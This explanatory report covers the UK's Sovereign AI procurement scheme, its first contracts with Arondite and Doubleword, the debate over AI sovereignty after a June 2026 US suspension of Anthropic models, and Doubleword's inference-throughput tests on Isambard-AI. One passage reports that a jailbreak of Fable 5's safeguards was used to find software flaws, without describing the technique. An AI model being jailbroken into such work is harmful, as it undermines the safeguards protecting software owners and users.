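# The First Contracts of the UK's Sovereign AI Procurement Scheme: Arondite and Doubleword

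## The awards of December 2026 and the terms needed to follow them

The UK government uses the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme to pay British companies to develop and test artificial intelligence (AI) for particular problems in the public sector. The scheme has up to £180 million to spend. Sovereign AI, the government body that runs it, also invests in British AI companies and gives them time on public supercomputers. On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, named the scheme's first two winners. Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million, and Doubleword, whose software makes AI models cheaper to run, won £2 million.

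Arondite already supplies parts of the armed forces with Cobalt, a software platform for coordinating military missions. Its new project, Sovereign Harness, will add two AI capabilities to Cobalt. According to the Cabinet Office press release announcing the project, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the Ministry of Defence should then be able to switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The project is part of Taskforce RAID's work to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly. The government announced the taskforce in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

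Doubleword's project, His Majesty's Token Service, runs for 18 months. The company will use computers in the UK to give government access to leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Both companies will do all the development work in the UK and keep the resulting intellectual property.

The two contracts total £5.1 million, about 2.8% of the scheme's £180 million lifetime ceiling. The ceiling was £100 million when the first competitions opened in August 2026, and *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) noted that the government had not committed to spending all of it on those competitions. The 2026 Budget added the other £80 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*). About £175 million therefore still has no named recipient. The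 next round opens on 7 December (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

### The week of the defence summit

The date partly explains how the government presented the awards. On 1 December it had held its first Defence Investment Summit, in London, where the Ministry of Defence launched a strategy to connect banks and investors with British defence firms (Business Quarter, *Britain launches new defence financing strategy*, 2026). Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, and John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), spoke at the summit and then contributed statements to the press release on the AI contracts. Narayan hosted the two winners at 11 Downing Street, the Chancellor's official residence, on the day of the summit.

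The summit was about private money. *Britain publishes long-awaited defence finance blueprint, promises reform* (Reuters, 2026) put private-capital pledges at about £16 billion and reported that the government cited £1 billion from that week alone. The Cabinet Office gave the week's figure as "nearly £1 billion", for defence and resilience together. These pledges are not directly connected to the procurement scheme, which spends public funds.

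The summit and the scheme both respond to complaints about how the state buys. Reuters reported that some firms and investors find defence procurement slow and hard to navigate, and Streeting promised to overhaul what he called a "complacent peacetime model". His remedies include a Defence Investment Unit, which will be a first point of contact for private investors, and a compliance "passport" to help companies through the ministry's rules. The AI scheme addresses the same problem through the government's role as a customer. A young company that struggles to win its first government contract can get one under the scheme for work it has yet to finish.

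The Cabinet Office also compared the awards with the £298 billion the government plans to spend on the armed forces over the next four years. The comparison gives little idea of the contracts' importance. The planned spending averages £74.5 billion a year, and at that rate the government spends an amount equal to Arondite's £3.1 million in about 22 minutes.

Funding for the larger plan is also in some doubt. Healey said in October that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap in it, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). Yet on the day of the summit the government was still putting off explaining how it would meet the shortfall, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026). That may be one reason ministers put such stress on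 value for money when they announced two quite small contracts.

### A scheme wider than defence

The scheme "is not only about defence", as the Cabinet Office said further down the press release, although someone who saw only the headlines could take it for a defence programme. The Ministry of Defence issued the release jointly with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. Streeting spoke only of the armed forces. Healey praised both companies and the whole £180 million programme, then added that "every pound we invest in defence must work twice", although 39% of the money awarded that day went to Doubleword, whose project is for government in general.

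The scheme invites bids on set public-sector problems, which it calls challenges, and only one of the first four is military. Salvador lists the others as productivity in the National Health Service, more efficient computing infrastructure, and security testing for AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. Arondite's contract matches the defence challenge and Doubleword's matches the computing one. The government has not yet named a winner for health or agent security, so the early results look more military than the programme's design.

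Several departments share responsibility for AI because Andy Burnham reorganised the government when he became prime minister in July 2026. He scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, until then the main department for AI, and added science to the business secretary's brief (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). "Digital" went back to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, leads the computing challenge with the Scaling Inference Lab of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. The Ministry of Defence works on the defence challenge and the National Cyber Security Centre on agent security, according to the government's *100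 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, now issues Sovereign AI's announcements jointly with Narayan, which suggests that the programme sits there.

### Models, tokens and chips

To understand Doubleword's promise to halve a cost, the reader needs some idea of what that cost consists of. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. The developer then stops adjusting them, and the trained model is a set of files that computers can load and run.

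Inference is running a trained model to get answers from it. A developer pays for a training run once, but somebody pays for inference every time an official asks for the summary of a letter, so the bill rises with use. Wraight reported that Doubleword describes inference as a fast-growing share of what companies and governments spend on AI. Doubleword has an interest in that being true, because it sells cheaper inference. The Cabinet Office also said that inference is a fast-growing share of AI spending, but gave no figure.

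Models take in and produce text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens long. Suppliers generally quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text a model produces than for the text it takes in.

Most of this work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed to draw images. A GPU performs thousands of small calculations at once, which suits language models because nearly all of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs are expensive to buy and use a lot of electricity. The cost of a token is therefore roughly the machine's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour.

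Better software can lower the cost of each token without new chips, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a machine costs £9 an hour and has a throughput of 1,000 tokens per second across all its users. It produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at £2.50 per million. If better software raises the throughput to 2,000 tokens per second, the cost falls to £1.25 per million. Doubleword attributes its earlier efficiency gain on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, to software alone. But if the machine stands idle for half the day, it costs the same per hour and produces half the tokens, which cancels the saving. A service with too few users may therefore be expensive however good its software is.

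The distinction between open-weight and closed models also matters for both contracts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access over the internet, so customers send their text to computers controlled by the developer or a partner, often in another country.

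For a government, much of the difference is about control. If it runs an open-weight model on British machines, sensitive text can stay in the country, and the developer cannot switch off a copy the government already holds. Someone has to run the model, however, which is the service Doubleword offers. Even if a model is hosted in Britain, a company in the United States or China may well have trained it, and a closed model may do the job better. According to Wraight, Doubleword's project will help government compare the performance, cost, speed and energy use of open models with those of closed models hosted overseas, using real government work.

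Arondite's contract deals with dependence on suppliers differently. If the Ministry of Defence can change models without rebuilding the underlying systems, it loses less when one supplier raises its prices or falls behind.

### Buying, granting and investing

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building work by public bodies, normally through competitions under published rules. Most of what governments buy already exists, but here the government is paying for research and development, and nobody can guarantee the results. The Cabinet Office release's statement that "British troops will get new AI" is therefore best read as describing the hoped-for result.

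With a grant, by contrast, the state contributes money to a project and the recipient accounts for how it spent it, but the state does not ordinarily receive a product or service in return. In a purchase, the state is a customer with a problem to solve and can judge whether the supplier has solved it. For a start-up, having that customer may be worth as much as the money, because later buyers can see that a government department has already used the product. The companies also benefit from keeping their intellectual property, because they can sell elsewhere what the government paid them to develop. The government gives up ownership of the result, which a buyer who funds development might have asked for.

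In an equity investment, the state buys shares. It gains if the company grows and can lose its money if the company fails, but the shares alone give it no software. Sovereign AI also makes such investments. In November 2026, its fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund for technologies with both civil and military uses, invested in Agon, a London company building a simulated battlefield for training and testing defence AI. The funding round raised $70 million and valued Agon at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together bought just under 16% of the company.

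The December awards, which Streeting called "these latest investments", are purchases in the financial sense. They should be judged by whether the government gets something useful for its £5.1 million.

The government could still become both a customer of Doubleword and a shareholder in it. Public Sector Executive named the company among six start-ups to which Sovereign AI was giving time on the AI Research Resource, the UK's public network of AI supercomputers. In return, Sovereign AI holds rights of first refusal on possible future investments, meaning that it can take up an investment before the company turns to others. If it did so, the government would want to buy Doubleword's tokens as cheaply as possible but, as a shareholder, would also want the company to profit from them.

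## Why the UK began backing its own AI suppliers, 2025 to 2026

The government began buying from British AI companies and taking shares in some of them because it wanted to keep more of the industry's profits and jobs in the country and worried about relying on foreign suppliers. The economic motive was there from the start, in the AI Opportunities Action Plan that ministers published in January 2025. The plan called for the UK to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" with "national champions" of its own, according to a July 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library. That November a Lords committee warned that Britain risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose young technology companies move abroad as they grow.

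One worry about depending on foreign AI suppliers is that a supplier or its government could cut off a service. A foreign government could also force a supplier to disclose British data, and a supplier could raise its prices if customers cannot easily leave. Events in 2025 and 2026 gave good evidence that access was at risk, but much less evidence that prices were.

### The shutdown of June 2026

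On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which limit what a country's companies may supply to foreigners. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

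The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too.

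British users probably lost less than some of the coverage implied. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5, the version for general use, into their work and lost it without warning, but it named none of them. Fable 5 was only days old and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos 5, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. A minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

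Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the government let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that it withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Organisations outside the United States had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring their access.

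Washington's response to Britain's request for an exemption may have troubled ministers more than the loss itself. The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend after the order lobbying for one. The Next Web reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence, because drones and cybersecurity now use the most capable models.

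The US government could issue such an order again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The Trump administration had still not published its framework for advanced models that month, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A court might limit the power, though. Export specialists told Reuters that the June order had a weak legal basis because foreign customers use the models remotely and nobody physically exports them.

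Suppliers also restrict access by choice. In September Anthropic reportedly declined to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, but gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The June order covered two models, and Americans lost access to them too, so it was not an attack on Britain. It is good evidence that a decision abroad can interrupt a service in the UK, but weaker evidence that Trump could shut down the UK's government by cutting off its American IT during a diplomatic dispute, as the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign, fears. The House of Lords Library also quoted Matthias Bauer, a trade-policy researcher, who was "highly sceptical" that Washington would do anything like this to Europe or the UK.

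The nearest precedents for deliberate disconnection involve individuals. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, later reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts after the United States sanctioned her too.

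### Disclosure and prices

The argument about data rests mainly on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law under which American authorities can require US-based companies to hand over data they hold, even if it is stored in another country. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

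Carniaux was describing a legal possibility, and his answer is not evidence that American authorities have taken British government data in this way. Ian Murray, then a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the Act means for government data. He pointed to data protection law, which requires organisations to protect personal data when they transfer it abroad.

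The risk of higher prices is mostly inferred from the fact that a customer who cannot leave a supplier has little power to resist a price rise. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that long contracts, technical complexity and unusual data formats make it expensive for public bodies to leave a supplier, a problem known as lock-in. It named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the few large companies on which many public systems depend, and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

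A British supplier can lock in its customers just as well, so buying British is not enough. The buyer also needs to be able to switch suppliers. Mary Mesaglio, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, told Computer Weekly after the June shutdown that organisations should, where possible, design "model-agnostic architectures", which are systems that can work with models from different suppliers. Arondite has promised the Ministry of Defence something similar.

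### American models on British soil

While it was setting up Sovereign AI, the government was also encouraging American companies to run their services from Britain. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered business customers the option of storing their data in the UK, known as data residency. The Ministry of Justice was the first to benefit, under an agreement giving 2,500 of its staff ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025). OpenAI was also planning Stargate UK with the American chip designer Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale, to run OpenAI's models on computers in the UK for specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters".

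This approach lets officials use a leading model immediately, without the state first having to develop a rival. Private companies do the building, and the UK government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal* describes plans for up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. The government argued there that "secure, sovereign servers" would improve privacy and make the country more resilient to cyber threats.

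American companies that store data in Britain are still subject to American law, so the CLOUD Act applies to OpenAI wherever it keeps the data. Since the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, British users would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been running it in London.

The same difficulty affects ordinary cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues found that the UK has substantial computing capacity within its borders, but that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of it. These companies manage the machines remotely with software called a control plane.

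Hosting plans can also fail for commercial reasons, even when the host is British-owned. In October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had left a deal with Nscale, a British company, for another UK data centre (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that the £2 billion site, at Loughton in Essex, also faced a wait until the 2030s for grid power. Nscale said it remained committed to the project.

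### How much independence is possible

George Williamson has made one of the more moderate cases for British AI. He previously ran the government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies, and in 2026 he became head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI and data science. According to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), he told The Guardian in October that the UK should not "depend solely" on systems it cannot inspect or control, because it might lose access to them through political or commercial pressure. He thinks the country should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

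Williamson conceded that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies. Lord Tarassenko, one of its senior advisers, had made a more ambitious case in the Lords in June, arguing that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, promised to look at the proposal but offered no money. The institute would benefit if ministers accepted either argument.

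The obvious objection to buying British is that a British model might be worse, or cost more for the same quality. Of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes magazine considered the most promising in the world in April 2026, 44 were American and one, the video company Synthesia, was British. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had raised $242.6 billion, more than 300 times the £500 million Sovereign AI started with. A department that had to buy British for every task would often choose the weaker product.

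Ministers do not propose to make departments do that. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the government would "continue to use the best technology" and welcome foreign investment. British systems can be useful without being the best if they are a reserve for when foreign ones fail or a way to bargain with foreign suppliers. A reserve costs money even when nobody needs it, and whether it is worth paying for depends on how badly an interruption would harm a public service. An office that summarises letters can wait much more easily than a military headquarters. In the Ministry of Defence's written answer *National Security* (March 2026), Luke Pollard, a defence minister, acknowledged that the concentration of AI development in a few overseas jurisdictions "raises challenges" for the armed forces.

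Another objection is that no country of Britain's size can do everything itself. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calculated that the United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. It thought that pursuing full control was counterproductive and that countries would gain more by using AI widely. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology industry body OpenUK, made a similar argument about software. Almost all commercial programs include open-source code, which people in many countries write and anyone may reuse, so she would prefer governments to make technology open rather than police where it comes from.

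Many supporters of British AI accept this. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think the UK cannot make its own frontier AI, meaning AI as capable as the world's most advanced models. They recommend running frontier models locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". That works for an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to agree to provide a copy. Turobov (2025) argued in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that who controls a system matters more than where the technology comes from. A government that controls its data and infrastructure can audit the AI it uses and change suppliers, even if many suppliers are foreign.

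Turobov also wanted the law to reserve a growing share of non-defence public AI contracts for British-owned companies. This would give them a predictable market, but less competition could also raise prices, one of the dangers that independence is supposed to prevent. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, questioned whether public investment without state-created demand would produce sovereignty or only "managed dependence". The government is trying to create that demand through the procurement scheme.

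### Five meanings of "sovereign"

People in this debate often disagree because they mean different things by "sovereign". In the Lords in June, a peer asked whether the government meant a complete British set of hardware, software and data, or something less. Baroness Lloyd answered that it meant "leverage over key parts of the value chain", the series of products and services that goes into AI. Narayan had told a parliamentary committee much the same in February, saying that a sovereign state has enough bargaining power to keep its access to critical inputs such as chips. It gets that power by securing enough supply, buying from several sources and ultimately building at home. This describes a goal for the whole country, but it does not help an official decide whether a particular product is sovereign. At least five separate tests are in use for that decision.

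**British ownership of the supplier** keeps profits in the country and makes it more likely that jobs and decisions stay there. It can be hard to establish, because a company can have its head office in London and most of its shareholders in California. It can also change quickly if a foreign company buys the supplier, although the government can review and block takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI.

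**Hosting in the UK** means the computers storing the data and running the model are in the country. This can reduce delays and help a customer meet British data rules.

**Control of the model** means being able to run, inspect and adapt it without the developer's continuing permission. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model has most of this control, but may not know what data the developer trained it on.

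**Control of the chips** means secure use of the machines that run the model. Under a stricter definition, the UK must also be able to replace those machines without a foreign company's cooperation, which it would currently struggle to do for the most advanced GPUs.

**Freedom from foreign law** means no foreign government can order the supplier to disclose data or stop the service. An American-owned company cannot offer this, even if all its staff and machines are in Britain.

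The table applies the tests to four arrangements. The last two are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | British-owned supplier | Hosted in the UK | Control of the model | Control of the chips | Free from foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, run by Anthropic in the United States | No | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT with UK data residency | No | Stored data | No | No | No |
| A British company's own model in an American cloud company's London data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
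| A Chinese open-weight model, run by a British company on a public supercomputer in Bristol | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but with American-designed chips | Mostly |

A department that fears a sudden shutdown should care most about controlling the model and the chips, while one that fears disclosure needs a supplier outside the reach of foreign courts. The Chinese model in the last row does well on both counts, yet Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either, "for obvious reasons". He did not give the reasons, but a user who runs a model on secure British computers still has to trust the people who trained it.

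In May 2026 the Commons science committee called for a single definition of sovereignty across the public sector and a strategy for where sovereignty matters most. Without a definition and a strategy, a minister can call almost any deal sovereign. The government used the term for OpenAI's data storage, which meets at most one of the five tests.

### From small projects to shares in companies

The organisation now called Sovereign AI began as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £500 million in funding. Its original aims were to invest in British companies, to create assets for them to use, such as data and computing capacity, and to make the UK the "partner of choice" for the leading AI companies, most of which are foreign. Its early work included an £8 million investment in OpenBind, a project to build a large public dataset for drug discovery, and a partnership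 with Anthropic, whose models Britain lost access to in June 2026.

Its first competition for companies was for small "proof of concept" projects, which show that an idea could work in principle. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, opened it in August 2025. Under the rules in Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI* (2025), any business registered in the UK could apply with a project costing between £50,000 and £120,000 and lasting one to three months. The work had to fit one of five themes: fundamental AI research, new materials, biology and health, defence and national security, or chip design. Companies could use simulated data and needed to develop only one critical component. All the work had to take place in the UK and finish by the end of March 2026. Arondite's later contract is worth about 26 times the maximum project cost.

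Sovereign AI formally launched on 16 April 2026 and announced its first equity investment, in the London company Callosum. Two Cambridge PhDs, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, founded Callosum to write software that lets different kinds of chip work together as one system. If the software works well, customers could mix chips from several makers and depend less on any one of them.

On the same day, Sovereign AI gave six other start-ups time on the AI Research Resource. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* described their work. Prima Mente studies brain diseases, and Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing. Cosine makes coding software for defence and other regulated industries, Cursive is developing AI agents that learn from use, and Odyssey builds models that simulate the physical world. Doubleword, the sixth,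 used its time to test its software on Isambard-AI.

Each company could receive up to a million GPU hours, equivalent to about 114 GPUs running continuously for a year. This can be worth more than cash to a small company, which might otherwise have to rent GPUs from an American cloud provider. In return, the government expects the companies to obey UK law, including copyright law. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns on technology policy, called the assurances on copyright "disingenuous". She wrote in The Times that some of the supported companies were based in Silicon Valley and would not disclose what data they had trained their models on. Odyssey, for example, has operations in California as well as a research team in the UK.

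Computing time can lead to investment. By mid-June Sovereign AI had bought shares in Cosine, one of the six companies given computing time in April, and in Ineffable Intelligence, an AI laboratory founded by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver. Doubleword also received computing time, but has so far gone on to win a government contract instead of investment.

On 8 June, four days before the American order, the government also published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy specialised chips for a new public supercomputer. In *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), Andy Hazell of the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI called the shutdown a "warning shot". He thought the benefit of the June announcements would depend on how quickly the country could turn its policies, chips and talent into a coherent strategy.

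### Datasets, laboratories and visas

Sovereign AI spends some of its money on resources that many companies can share. Its Strategic Assets programme pays for datasets and for automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments with little human help. The first round, in April 2026, had £9 million for grants of at least £1 million each, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*. The fund hoped to expand the programme to as much as £160 million over four years.

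The fund can pay the full eligible cost of an asset if its creator will not profit from it and will open it to everyone. A creator who expects to profit can normally get no more than half of the eligible cost, or up to 70% in special cases, and must cover the rest from private sources. Companies, universities and charities can apply, and foreign organisations can take part as junior partners.

Sovereign AI also refunds visa costs for companies that recruit researchers and engineers from abroad. The refunds cover application fees, employers' charges for sponsoring foreign workers and the surcharge that migrants pay towards the health service. Companies in which Sovereign AI holds shares qualify automatically. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* extends the refunds to companies it supports in other ways, including through procurement contracts, if they meet further criteria. Arondite and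 Doubleword may therefore qualify.

### Agon and the move into defence

In June Baroness Lloyd listed five priority areas for Sovereign AI: efficient computing, new AI models, health, scientific discovery, and making AI trustworthy. Defence was not listed separately, although the 2025 competition had included it and the grants programme already listed it. After the government reorganisation in July, Narayan became minister for AI, attending Cabinet and holding posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department, as UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records. On 23 November he announced the investment in Agon, which is building a simulated battlefield for defence AI.

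Agon was the first company that Sovereign AI and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund invested in together. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, founded it with Junaid Hussain, who earlier co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. Agon's simulation should let developers check cheaply whether, for example, a drone's AI still behaves as intended when an enemy jams its communications. Such testing now happens mostly in the real world, where it is slow and expensive.

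The investment also shows that the government applies the ownership test loosely. Agon has a second office in Berlin, and its private investors include the American firm Lux Capital and the European firms Northzone and Lakestar. Constant described its purpose as building defence AI "in Europe, for Europe", while the Cabinet Office presented the deal as a way to strengthen British capabilities and reduce dependence on overseas infrastructure. The government may have to accept foreign shareholders to keep a growing company in Britain, because a large funding round is hard to fill from public funds alone. At the Budget the Chancellor added £140 million to Sovereign AI's investment fund, bringing the announced total to £640 million, and gave it a new area to invest in, AI for industry and physical machines.

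## Doubleword's tests on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, April to July 2026

Doubleword received computing time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in April 2026. When the Cabinet Office announced the company's contract, it said Doubleword had "tripled this efficiency" on the machine, apparently meaning the amount of AI output for a given cost. The Cabinet Office gave no source, but the claim matches a result in *Throughputmaxxing*, a July 2026 post on the company's blog by co-founder Fergus Finn. Finn reported that a small part of the machine produced 5,856 tokens per second with near-standard settings and 17,634 after software changes.

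Finn published the commands and the altered code, so anyone with similar chips can repeat the test. That makes the threefold figure fairly trustworthy as a measurement. It is a less reliable guide to what a government department would save, because Finn started from settings that were easy to improve and tuned the system for work that isn't urgent.

### One node of 1,362

Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. It has 1,362 computers, or nodes, each with four of Nvidia's GH200 chips, for a total of 5,448 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. In November 2025 it ranked 11th in the world on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Doubleword used one node, less than a thousandth of the machine, for the threefold result.

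A GH200 combines a GPU with a CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers. The GPU has 96 GB of very fast memory and the CPU has 120 GB of slower memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. Each node has four of these chips, so it has 864 GB in total. Data can move faster between a GPU and its own CPU than between two GPUs in the same node, and Doubleword used this in another test, FlashOffload.

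The machine's liquid cooling adds about 6% to the electricity its computers use, while the university puts the figure for a traditional air-cooled supercomputer at 90% to 100%.

On this node Finn used the free software vLLM to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a setup guide from vLLM's developers. DeepSeek divided most of the parameters into groups called experts, and the model uses a few experts for each token. This "mixture-of-experts" design reduces calculation, but the computer still has to hold every expert in memory. The model takes up about 160 GB, which is too much for one of the GPUs, but four can hold it easily. Finn tested a preview version, which DeepSeek has since replaced with a more capable one.

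### Attention, caches and batches

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt and can work on thousands of tokens at once. It then produces its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Decoding is slower because each new token depends on the one before it.

For each new token, the model uses a calculation called attention to work out how relevant the earlier tokens are and combine information from the most relevant ones. The software keeps intermediate results in a cache to avoid repeating earlier calculations. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every request in progress needs its own.

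A batch is a group of requests that the GPUs process together. Batching saves money because a GPU has to fetch parameters from memory at every step, and it can use each fetched parameter for many requests. Memory limits the size of a batch, since new requests have to wait when the caches of the current ones have filled it.

In Finn's benchmark, each prompt was 1,024 tokens of random text, and the model had to produce exactly 1,024 tokens in reply, even if it would normally have stopped sooner. To maximise batching, the test program sent requests without pausing, and Finn raised the number being processed at once until the caches filled the available memory.

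### From 5,856 to 17,634 tokens a second

vLLM's developers had no recommended settings for a node of four GH200s, so Finn adapted their settings for a machine with eight H200s, a related Nvidia chip. With 2,048 requests in progress, the node produced 5,856 output tokens per second, or 1,464 per GPU.

These settings split the work of each layer of the model between the four GPUs. A layer is one of the many calculation stages that text passes through in turn. This is a sensible way to handle attention in most models, because they divide it into parallel parts called heads. Each head has its own section of the cache, so each GPU can take some of the heads and store only their sections.

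DeepSeek's models instead use multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek engineers He, Wang and colleagues (2025) described. It saves memory by compressing the cached results for all the heads into one shared set of numbers. Because the heads share this cache, the GPUs can't split it by head, and each GPU has to store all of it. Finn's node was therefore holding four copies of the same cache.

To remedy this, Finn gave each GPU a full copy of the attention parameters and a quarter of the requests, so that each GPU stored a cache only for its own requests. The extra parameter copies used much less memory than the duplicate caches had. Output rose to 12,802 tokens per second, 2.2 times the baseline, with 2,752 requests in progress. The new layout also stopped the GPUs from repeating many small calculations for one another's requests. Finn did not measure how much of the gain came from this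 rather than from the extra room for caches.

The rise from 12,802 to 17,634 came from faster arithmetic. Developers often store parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation rounds them to numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. DeepSeek supplies the experts' parameters, which make up most of the model, in 4-bit form.

The GPU in a GH200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly as the newer Blackwell chips can. Software has to convert the numbers first, and vLLM converts them to 16 bits by default. Hopper GPUs can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so Finn switched to Humming, software from the Chinese company Ant Group that converts the 4-bit numbers to 8 bits. The parameters still took up only 4 bits each in memory.

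Faster arithmetic helps only if arithmetic is the bottleneck. With a small batch of requests, the GPU spends most of its time fetching parameters rather than calculating. Finn estimated that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on Isambard-AI when a batch exceeds about 1,300 requests, and the test batches were larger than that. A power limit on the chips made this bottleneck worse. In practice, they performed 583 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 990 trillion in their specification.

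Doubling the speed of the experts' arithmetic raised total output by only 38%, because the GPUs have other work to do. Finn's timings also suggest that there is room for further gains:

- The experts' calculations took 30.3 of the roughly 78 milliseconds in each decoding step, and ran at about 30% of the hardware's theoretical limit.
- Communication between chips took 10.8 milliseconds, when the links could in theory have done it in about 3.
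- A set of small preparatory operations took 12.6 milliseconds, of which only about 2 went on moving data.

If Doubleword reached the theoretical limit on all three, which is unlikely, each step would take about half as long.

Finn argued that 8-bit arithmetic should not make the model's answers worse, because DeepSeek used it with these same 4-bit parameters during training. This is a good argument, but Finn did not report a test of the answers. Humming at first left out some of the scaling factors that restore rounded numbers to their proper size, and Doubleword had to correct it. A standard test would show whether the corrected version works properly. vLLM's developers, for example, report that the same model scored 94% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

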